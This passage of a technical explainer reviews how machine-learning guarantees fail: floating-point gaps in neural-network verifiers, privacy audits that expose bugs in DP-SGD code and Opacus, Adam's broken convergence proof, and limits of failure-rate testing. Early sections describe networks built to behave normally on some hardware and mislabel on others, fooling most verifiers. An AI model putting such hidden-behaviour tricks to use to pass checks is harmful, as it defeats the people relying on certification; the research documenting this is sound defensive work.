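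Szász and colleagues prove that more advanced methods of calculating bounds have the same problem. Interval bound propagation is practically sound if the machine always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the order can vary, the verifier needs to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard in general.

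They also tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, in ten configurations, using networks built to classify handwritten digits normally on some machines and mislabel nearly all of them on others. One of these networks, running on a GPU in PyTorch, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. A practically sound verifier should not certify any image for such a network.

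| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, middle case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues think the four successes in the middle case were lucky, because nothing in those verifiers' methods guarantees them. The hardest network shows a gap in the verifiers' proofs, but it behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, and no one observed it failing on a real machine.

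### Earlier numerical failures

An earlier network, built by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, exploited numerical errors in the optimisation software inside a verifier. More careful arithmetic in the verifier can fix that problem. When Szász and colleagues tried this network, it fooled only three of the eight configurations that gave a result.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using a method meant to make them robust. They did not tamper with either network. They took 32 certified images from each set and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. For each of five ways of computing the network, they then searched the certified region around each dimmed image for an image that the network labelled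 differently. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It succeeded in half of the cases for the fastest and least accurate way of computing the network, and in about a fifth for the other four.

CROWN, a looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds prevented false certifications here. This suggests a simple remedy, verifying the network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing ensures that the numerical error is smaller than the safety margin, so a guarantee would still require a proven bound on the error.

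### Certificates that include rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, March 2026) gives such a proof. It builds on a fast type of certificate that uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at x is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin is at least 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5 everywhere in the region.

Increasing L can't account for rounding, since rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead calculates how far the computed margin can be from the real-number one, and subtracts this error twice:

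computed margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ covers the error at x, and E₂ covers the error at any other input in the region. If they are 0.2 and 0.25 in the example, 0.05 is left and the certificate holds.

The error limits hold for any order of addition. For a sum of n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. With 3,072 inputs, this factor is 0.018% in 32-bit arithmetic and 348% in 16-bit arithmetic. For Murray's models, the method certifies nothing at 16 bits, but at 64 bits it certifies everything that the real-number method does.

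The cost at 32 bits depends on the task. The table gives the share of test cases that each method certified:

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

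For the last column, the developer also runs the model in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the measurements to tighten the error limits. CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are very large compared with ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A handwriting network with the same architecture but smaller inputs loses only 1.2 percentage points.

Checking one case took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per model. Murray compared this with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. In its standard 32-bit mode, GPUPoly verified 90% of the digit images but at most 0.02% of the images in the four other sets tested.

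Murray checked the theory behind the method in the proof checker Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theorem also assumes that the machine rounds each operation in the standard way, so it excludes some of the specialised code that makes networks fast. Murray tested the method on fully connected networks with at most twelve hidden layers.

### Verifying the program itself

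Another approach is to verify the code that runs, including its rounding. This could help with a function such as *SoftSign*, x/(1 + |x|), which mathematically never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never falling would therefore not apply to the program.

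A benchmark tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 15 minutes of computing time for each. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, although its 2022 and 2023 versions gave many wrong verdicts because of a programming error that went unnoticed until an earlier version of the benchmark exposed it. Of the 331 cases based on existing control and prediction networks, which have at most a few hundred neurons, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven verifiers solved none.

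If a network has very few inputs, a developer can avoid proofs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds each input to a limited set of values and runs the deployed program on every combination. The check is exact and accounts for all the rounding on that machine. Two inputs with 256 values each give 65,536 combinations, which are easy to run. Four inputs give 4.3 billion, and a 784-pixel image gives about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

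### Removing the ambiguity

Developers can also change the deployed network to make it easier to verify. One way is to use software that fixes the order of addition so that every run gives the same result. *TAO* notes that this slows programs down and takes considerable engineering work.

A second way is *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/16. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't change the total as long as the total fits in the available bits. The network then rounds only at specified points, and a verifier can reproduce that rounding exactly. Many small devices already use 8-bit networks of this kind to save memory and power.

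The developer has to verify the network after converting it, because a property that holds for the original may fail for the fixed-point version. Conversion also makes verification harder in practice, because rounding turns each neuron's smooth slope into many steps, and the linear methods that work well for real-number networks become very slow. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made bit-exact verification up to about a thousand times faster than with earlier tools, though for networks much smaller than those that real-number verifiers can handle.

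Henzinger and colleagues also proved that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. That version allows claims about individual bits of the output, and it treats the number of bits as part of the problem, written so compactly that a short description can specify an enormous number. For a network whose numbers are already in a given format, verification is NP-complete, just as it is for real numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) draw this distinction in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* to correct the view, often drawn from the PSPACE result, that fixed-point networks are fundamentally harder to verify. Some cases are still much slower in practice, since problems in the same class can differ greatly in difficulty.

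### Whether ordinary networks are affected

Szász et al. and Zombori et al. deliberately built networks that fail. A developer might reply that nobody would build such a network by accident, so certificates for ordinary networks are still reliable.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Murray, who tested three ordinarily trained networks with a certifier that ignores rounding. It certified more than 20,000 test images in total. For each one, Murray searched for an image within the standard distance (between 0.141 and 0.3, depending on the network) that the 32-bit program labelled differently, and found none, though the search can miss counterexamples. False certificates did exist for specially chosen images, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Most test images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

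Manino and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence. Real-number verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 of the claims in their benchmark. When they ran these counterexamples on the 32-bit code, they reproduced a violation for all but two of the claims. This tests only the verifiers' "false" verdicts, not the "true" verdicts that users rely on.

For a small network that the user has trained and runs in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is probably a minor risk. The margin is smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, where Murray found false certificates at distances of up to 0.009. These distances are still well below the standard ones but thousands of times larger than those in 32-bit arithmetic.

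The reply doesn't work for networks from someone else, and checking such networks is one of the main uses of a verifier. Murray altered the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger. The digit network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier that ignores rounding still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 204 for the clothing network and at least 370 for the photograph network. The certifier that accounts for rounding certified no images for any of the altered networks.

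## Testing a guarantee by attack: privacy audits

Researchers test privacy guarantees much as Murray tested certificates, with experiments called *audits* that try to show that an algorithm violates its guarantee. This works well for privacy because a privacy guarantee is a limit on an attacker's success.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A trained model can give away what was in its training data. If a hospital's model is unusually confident about one patient, an attacker may conclude that the hospital trained it on that patient's record. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn in this way. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

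P(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001.

Now suppose an attacker looks at the trained model and guesses whether training used the record. If S is the set of models for which the attacker answers yes, the definition becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

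With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly answers yes 1% of the time can recognise at most about 2.7% of the models that did use the record. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the limit at the same false positive rate is far above 100% and has no effect.

Developers often accept values that large because stronger privacy protection lowers accuracy. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite results on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best accuracy was about 60% with ε near 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Models without privacy protection exceed 99%.

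### Training with noise

The standard method for private training is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each update has five steps:

1. Sample: put each record in the batch independently, with probability q.
2. Clip: calculate the gradient for each record in the batch, and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise: add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
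5. Normalise: divide by the batch size, and use the result to update the model.

Clipping limits one record's effect on the sum to C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. With σ = 10, for example, the shift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An attacker who recognises half of the noisy sums that include the record will also flag at least 46% of those that don't, which is barely better than guessing. Sampling also helps, because a record has no effect on the updates that leave it out.

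A program called an *accountant* combines the privacy loss from all the updates into one ε for the whole training run. The usual proof allows the attacker to see the noisy result of every update. It also relies on *post-processing*, the property that no calculation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

### How an audit works

The limit on the attacker's success also works in reverse. If an attack does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. An audit goes as follows:

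1. Choose a dataset and one extra record, usually one that should stand out, such as a mislabelled image.
2. Train many models with the extra record and many without it.
3. Measure each model's loss on the extra record, and guess that training used the record if the loss is below some threshold.
4. Calculate the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β.
5. Calculate the smallest ε that is consistent with these rates:

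ε ≥ ln( (1 − β − δ) / α ).

Suppose δ is negligible and the attack has 1% false positives and 50% false negatives. Then ε is at least ln(0.5/0.01) = ln 50, or about 3.9. This refutes a claim of ε = 1, under which the attack could recognise at most 2.7% of the models instead of 50%.

These rates come from a limited number of models, so a real audit replaces α and β with upper confidence limits. Most audits use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives valid limits for a proportion at any sample size. For the same observed rates, at 95% confidence, the results are:

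| Models trained on each dataset | Upper limit on α | Upper limit on β | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4% | 60.2% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 53.1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 51.0% | 3.7 |

All three refute ε = 1. Without the confidence limits, an attack that happened to produce no false positives would seem to prove that ε is infinite. The limits also restrict how much an audit can detect. With 1,000 models on each dataset, even an attack that makes no errors shows only that ε is at least 5.6. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 in this way would take about 11,000 models on each dataset, however badly the algorithm leaks.

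### A published guarantee that failed

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, far better than earlier private methods.

The auditors took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label, added a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and inserted it into the 60,000 training images. They used preliminary runs to choose this image from 25 candidates and to set the loss threshold. They then discarded the models from those runs, because reusing them would have repeated the spam-filter developer's mistake.

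Tramèr and colleagues then trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. The attack recognised 4,922 of the first group and wrongly flagged 174 of the second. It was a weak attack, missing 95% of the models trained with the image, but if ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives should have recognised at most about 216. With less than a one in ten billion chance of error, ε is above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The researchers estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence. Training that many takes about eight hours on one graphics processor.

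The cause was a coding error. The loss function divided each record's contribution by the batch size before the program clipped it. The code then divided by the batch size again when it calculated how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The error was not apparent because training went well and the program reported the ε that its formula gave. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which lowers the accuracy considerably.

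A check that takes much less computation would also have caught the error. If one record can move a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records can't be longer than B × s, but in the original code it exceeded that limit.

### Shuffled batches

An algorithm can also lose its guarantee without a coding error if it doesn't choose batches the way the proof requires. The proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently, but most deep-learning programs shuffle the whole dataset and cut it into batches of equal size. Shuffling is faster because independent sampling needs random access to data that may not fit in memory, and because independent sampling produces batches of varying size, which many systems handle badly. Many developers therefore shuffle the data but report the ε for independent sampling.

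Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private is DP-SGD?*, calculated how much difference this can make. With 100,000 updates, σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.000001, ε is at most 3 with independent sampling and at least 14.45 with shuffling. The attacker's limit, e^ε, rises from about 20 to about 1.9 million.

Shuffling leaks more here because the batches are no longer independent. Chua and colleagues compare a dataset with a copy in which a blank replaces the target record. Every batch has the same number of places, so the batches that contain only other records can reveal which batch holds the target's place. The attacker can then concentrate on that batch. With independent sampling, the other batches give no information about where the target is. Shuffling isn't always worse, since for large enough ε it needs a smaller δ than independent sampling does.

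These calculations are for a simplified version of the algorithm. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited actual training with shuffled data in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. For a small network trained on pictures of clothing with a claimed ε of 1, they measured lower bounds on ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The second result is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that large batches are safe.

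Careless shuffling weakened privacy further. Some programs cut the data into batches and then shuffle only the order of the batches. With a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 for this version and 0.29 for one that shuffles the data only partly. They found such variations in 2.6% of the public repositories they examined, which contained non-private training code of the kind developers often adapt for private training.

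Two years later, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, still describe shuffling with the wrong ε as the usual practice. They also list newer sampling methods that are nearly as convenient as shuffling and have guarantees close to those for independent sampling. One puts each record in a single batch chosen at random and lets batch sizes vary.

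### A divisor that depends on the data

The last step of DP-SGD divides by the batch size. Dividing by a fixed number is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and Chua and colleagues treat the divisor as part of the learning rate. But in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that in many programs the divisor isn't fixed. Some divide by the actual number of records in the batch, and others by the expected number, Nq, where N is the size of the dataset. Adding the target record can change either number, and the usual proof doesn't account for this because it covers only the sum before the division.

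For example, suppose a dataset has 999 records without the target and 1,000 with it, and every batch contains every record. Dividing by 1,000 instead of 999 makes the noise 0.1% smaller. An attacker can't detect that difference from a single parameter, but a model with a million parameters provides a million samples of the noise, enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 0.07%.

An attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients to isolate the noise. They could recognise half of the updates that used the target record with a false positive rate of about 8%, compared with 46% for σ = 10 above. With 10,000 records, the false positive rate is about 44%. The leak grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the size of the dataset. Adding more noise doesn't remove the leak, because the attacker is measuring the noise itself.

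Wang and colleagues prove general versions of these results. At a false negative rate of 0.5, they find that the false positive rate can be below 0.2 in some cases where the usual analysis puts it above 0.4. These figures are theoretical and don't come from an attack. When each batch includes only some of the records, the proof also assumes the attacker has extra information about which ones, so the actual leak may be smaller.

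Wang and colleagues then audited single updates from four published methods: DPSGD-HF, DPSUR, DP-FETA and PrivImage. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. The excess was smaller for DPSUR, which divides by the actual batch size, than for the other three, which they ran with the expected batch size.

The audit gave the attacker very favourable conditions. The attacker knew both datasets, which had four and five images, and saw the update directly. The audit quickly becomes more demanding as the dataset grows, so Wang and colleagues couldn't test realistic sizes or whole training runs. They warn that this limit of the audit doesn't show that larger datasets are safe. For 60,000 images, their theory still gives the three methods that use the expected batch size a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed, while DPSUR's guarantee stays close to the claim. An attacker with only a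 hospital's finished model would find this attack much harder.

Earlier audits of DP-SGD did not find this problem because they tested versions without the division. An audit of the algorithm in the proof can therefore pass even if the program people run has a leak.

### Opacus and the rounded batch size

Three of the four methods use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training. Wang and colleagues also read through its code and found that the divisor had changed over time. With independent sampling and the default setting, which averages the gradients, the table in their appendix gives:

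| Opacus version | Divisor |
|---|---|
| 0.12–0.13 | Actual batch size |
| 0.14–0.15 | Expected batch size |
| 1.0–1.5.4 | Expected batch size, rounded down |

These changes also affected the audit. The published code for DPSGD-HF uses version 0.13, and the code for DP-FETA and PrivImage uses version 1.0, although all three papers describe dividing by the expected batch size. Wang and colleagues therefore reran all three methods with version 0.15, which matches the papers' descriptions. They audited the rounded version separately, using DP-FETA's code on three and four images, and found that it also leaked more than claimed.

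Rounding down usually helps, because adding one record rarely changes the rounded number. When it does, the change is much larger than it would have been without rounding. With q = 0.005, the expected batch size is 700.995 for 140,199 records and 701 for 140,200, so the divisor jumps from 700 to 701. This reduces the noise by 0.14%, compared with 0.0007% without rounding. At this sampling rate, adding a record causes such a jump for only one dataset size in 200, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record. Wang and colleagues calculate that over 200 updates the guarantee for the pair in this example can be weaker than the one Opacus reports.

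Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, also found that Opacus uses the private size of the dataset. They describe this as a violation for small datasets and note that a similar issue, reported more than two years earlier, was still unpatched. According to Wang and colleagues, the ε measured in the earlier report was about 2.5, while Opacus's stated value was about 1.2, though the stated value was accurate for large datasets. Cebere and colleagues notified the maintainers of the libraries they tested and planned to add an account of how the bugs were addressed.

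Users can avoid the problem by dividing by a number they choose without looking at the data. They can also set Opacus 1.5.4 to sum the gradients without dividing. Another option is to define neighbouring datasets as datasets of the same size that differ in one record. The expected batch size is then the same for both, so dividing by it is harmless. But the resulting guarantee typically needs about twice as much noise, and it doesn't hide the number of records. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states which datasets count as neighbours.

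### Looking inside the program

Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, and a successful attack doesn't show where the error is. Cebere and colleagues built a tool that checks the steps inside a program instead. It runs the program on one dataset, records the output of every step that adds noise, and replays those outputs when it runs the program on a neighbouring dataset. Everything outside the noise steps should be identical in the two runs, so any difference means that private data has reached a part of the program that shouldn't depend on it.

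The tool also compares what goes into each noise step in the two runs. For example, suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count, and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. The input to the noise step is 6 with three records and 8 with four. The change is 2, so the program adds too little noise, and the tool can detect this from two runs without statistics.

Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. In IBM's Diffprivlib, one regression method calculated how much noise it needed using only the lower end of a feature's range. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine could run two noisy calculations on the same column but count only one, so the true ε for that column could be twice the reported one. In Synthcity, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero.

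The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy, but this doesn't prove that their code is correct. It tests only the datasets and program paths that someone chooses, and it can easily miss an error that occurs in one run out of 10,000.

### What it means when an attack fails

The true ε of an algorithm is the smallest value that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack. A correct proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit gives a lower limit because it tries only some datasets and attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their mislabelled digit had failed to expose the leak, the guarantee would not have been confirmed, since another record might have exposed it. Held-out data can give an upper limit on a model's error rate because that rate is an average over cases a developer can sample, but nobody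 can draw a random sample of all possible attacks.

Suppose a proof gives ε = 8 and an audit finds only 0.5. The proof may be loose, or the attack weak. The audit may also have used too few models or tested a weaker attacker than the proof allows for.

Modi and colleagues report that audits of DP-SGD have come within 30% of the proved ε under several assumptions about the attacker, so the proofs can't be very loose in those settings. Ertan and van Dijk show that no better proof can give a strong privacy guarantee for training with very little noise. If the program makes 10,000 updates in one pass through shuffled data and σ is below about 0.23, an attacker who sees every update can achieve false positive and false negative rates that add up to at most 55%, compared with 100% for guessing.

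Many developers release only the final model, and the true ε against someone who sees nothing else may be much lower. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025) propose a simple formula for this case that assumes the model is linear. It predicted audit results well in their experiments, but they also constructed artificial examples in which it underestimates the leak, so it isn't a guarantee.

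Audits that use less computation, such as those that train only one model, can also miss more privacy leakage. One-run audits include or leave out each of many records at random, then count how many of these choices an attacker guesses correctly from the model. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the attacker should guess at most about 73% correctly on average, so 900 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute the claim. However, *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that such audits don't seem to reach the true ε for some algorithms, even with a lot of data. As an extreme example, a program that published one of its training records at random would have no finite ε when δ is 0, but the attacker would learn about only one record and still guess about half of the 1,000 choices correctly. Annamalai and colleagues avoided one-run audits for DP-SGD because the results weren't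 tight enough.

Modi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a low audited value can mislead. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores the records during training and drops the ones that look out of place. Each score depends only on the record itself and the privately trained model, so they could prove that the filter leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. In audits that planted an unusual image in the training data, the measured ε fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little accuracy.

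This may be because the filter removes the kind of record that auditors plant. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered algorithm is more private than the theory predicts, or current audits miss some of the leakage. They also checked whether the filter exposed other records instead, and found none that leaked as much as the planted image does without the filter. They still describe the audited value as a measure of vulnerability to current attacks, and better attacks could raise it.

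## Deciding how far to rely on the algorithm

A guarantee can fail to hold without doing harm. The clearest cases are *optimisers*, the methods that adjust a network's parameters to reduce its loss. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced the most popular one, Adam, in 2014 with a proof that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the proof is wrong by giving a very simple problem on which Adam fails. Developers still used Adam, or its close variant AdamW, to train GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

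### Adam without its proof

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter in proportion to m/√v. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how far back m and v reach, respectively. For example, v covers roughly the last 20 steps when β₂ is 0.95 and roughly the last 1,000 when it is 0.999.

In the counterexample, the only parameter, x, lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the slope of the loss is 3 at every third step and −1 at the other two. The slopes add up to 1 over three steps, so the best value is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent reaches it because each cycle moves x down by 3 units and up by 2. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides each slope by roughly the size of the most recent slopes. The large slope moves x down by only 1.05 units, while the two small ones move it up by 0.76 and 0.97, so x drifts up to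 1, the worst possible value.

Nobody uses a β₂ of 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also prove that for any settings with β₁ below √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails. This includes the usual values for language models, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) uses the same cycle of three slopes to extend the result to all values of β₁ and β₂, and to other optimisers such as Muon.

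However, this cycle does very little harm at the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95. Adam then moves in the wrong direction only if the large gradient is between 2 and about 2.003, and its average loss is at most about 0.002 above the best. A more harmful example needs large gradients so rare that each one has mostly decayed from Adam's running averages before the next arrives.

The counterexamples are also constructed for settings that are already fixed, whereas developers choose settings to suit a problem they already have. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed problem Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1, though with noisy gradients it may only get near a point where the gradient is zero. For shuffled data in 100 batches, the proof requires β₂ to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1, far closer than the default of 0.999.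 The paper doesn't claim that this threshold is tight.

So the new theorem doesn't cover normal use either, but it is useful for choosing β₂, which should be higher when batches are small. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best β₂ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 with batches of 64 and 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a repaired optimiser, AMSGrad, which prevents v from decreasing. Its convergence proof also had a gap, which Tran and Le (2019) found and fixed in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. Most developers still use Adam rather than AMSGrad.

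### Training where the proofs predict divergence

Many convergence proofs limit the step size. For example, the loss 10x² has slope 20x, so a gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 20η. With η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks. With η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2 and x diverges. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic is stable only if the curvature, here 20, is below 2/η.

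Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature of the loss while training networks on the whole dataset at every step. The curvature rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed there or slightly above. In one run with η = 0.01, the parameters began to oscillate once the curvature passed 2/η = 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then kept falling, though unevenly. Steps small enough to keep the curvature below 2/η also worked, but in one comparison training took 3,700 iterations instead of 1,000.

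Real training uses small batches and optimisers such as AdamW. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in most of its tests on language models with up to 787 million parameters, though the pattern disappeared when the step size or the batch was small enough. Theorists have started to explain it. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence in this regime for a class of simple functions, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) includes that result as a special case. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) accurately predicts an optimiser's average path, but the calculation is feasible only for small networks.

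Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested the proofs more directly by measuring the quantities they rely on. Typical proofs imply that the gradient after a step, multiplied by the step, should be negative on average. In nearly all of the deep-learning runs it was positive, yet the loss still fell. The curve 10x² shows how this can happen. A gradient-descent step with learning rate η = 0.09 moves x from 1 to −0.8, where the slope is −16. Multiplying that slope by the step, −1.8, gives +28.8, yet the loss drops from 10 to 6.4.

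They also measured how far an argument for convex (bowl-shaped) losses applies. The argument would still work for the language model BERT, but with a bound up to ten times worse. It fails completely for GPT-2, even though GPT-2 trained well.

### When success counts as evidence

Developers can reasonably keep using Adam because the training log records the loss at every step, so they can check directly for the low loss that its theorem was meant to guarantee. They may not know that a better optimiser would have reached a lower loss, but they can still measure how good the model is on held-out data.

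Logs usually don't record the property that a safety or privacy guarantee covers. The private training method with 4,096 times too little noise reached excellent accuracy, and the missing noise probably helped. A robot that hits someone once in 100,000 trips can run for months without a collision. Good results in practice are evidence for these guarantees only if someone has measured the promised property itself, often enough to detect a failure.

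### Testing the finished model

Suppose a finished model goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

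When failures are rare, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter limit on the failure rate than Hoeffding's inequality. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 0.1% and Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.2%. If there are failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit still applies, and is about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two. For a simulated four-legged robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

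Stricter claims require many more trials. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. A better formula can't avoid this, because a model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, and its record then looks the same as that of a model that never fails. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) argues similarly that even if every observed cost is identical and below the limit, a valid test must allow for rare high costs that haven't appeared yet.

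A partial proof can reduce the number of trials needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers programs that someone has proved correct on part of their inputs. If the proof covers all but 0.1% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, then an overall failure rate of one in a billion requires a rate of only one in a million on the remaining inputs. Testing for that rate takes 3 million trials on those inputs.

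The limit applies to a single use. With a limit of 0.5% per action, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that 1,000 actions could have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. The limit is also an upper bound, so it can be well above an estimate of the failure rate. After ten clean trials the limit is 26%, while a Bayesian who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next trial at 1 in 12. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits in later decisions for the sake of caution can backfire. For example, a company might reject a new model with 300 clean trials because its limit is 1%, and keep an old one that is known to fail 0.8% of the time.

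### Related trials, reused tests and changed conditions

Only independent trials count in the rule. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of pages from one bank statement, which a program is likely to read either all correctly or all badly. If 3,000 test trips use only 30 different warehouse layouts, and each layout either causes failures or doesn't, the test has only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10%.

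Reusing a test also weakens it, as in the example of the 1,000 spam filters. If a company tests ten versions of a model, each of which fails once in 1,000 trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes 3,000 trials. If the company fixes the ten versions in advance and divides the 5% among them, each must pass 5,300 trials. If it instead studies the failures, retrains the model and repeats the same trials, the test has become training data, and the company needs fresh trials.

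The limit also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test trips were on wet floors, and none of them failed. The failure rate on wet floors could still be almost 10%. If a fifth of winter trips are on wet floors, the overall failure rate in winter could be about 2%, which is 20 times the limit from the test.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

An algorithm can run such a test itself. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues described a general design for this, which they call *Seldonian* algorithms:

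1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate model, by any method.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit on the behaviour the user wants to avoid.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is low enough, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

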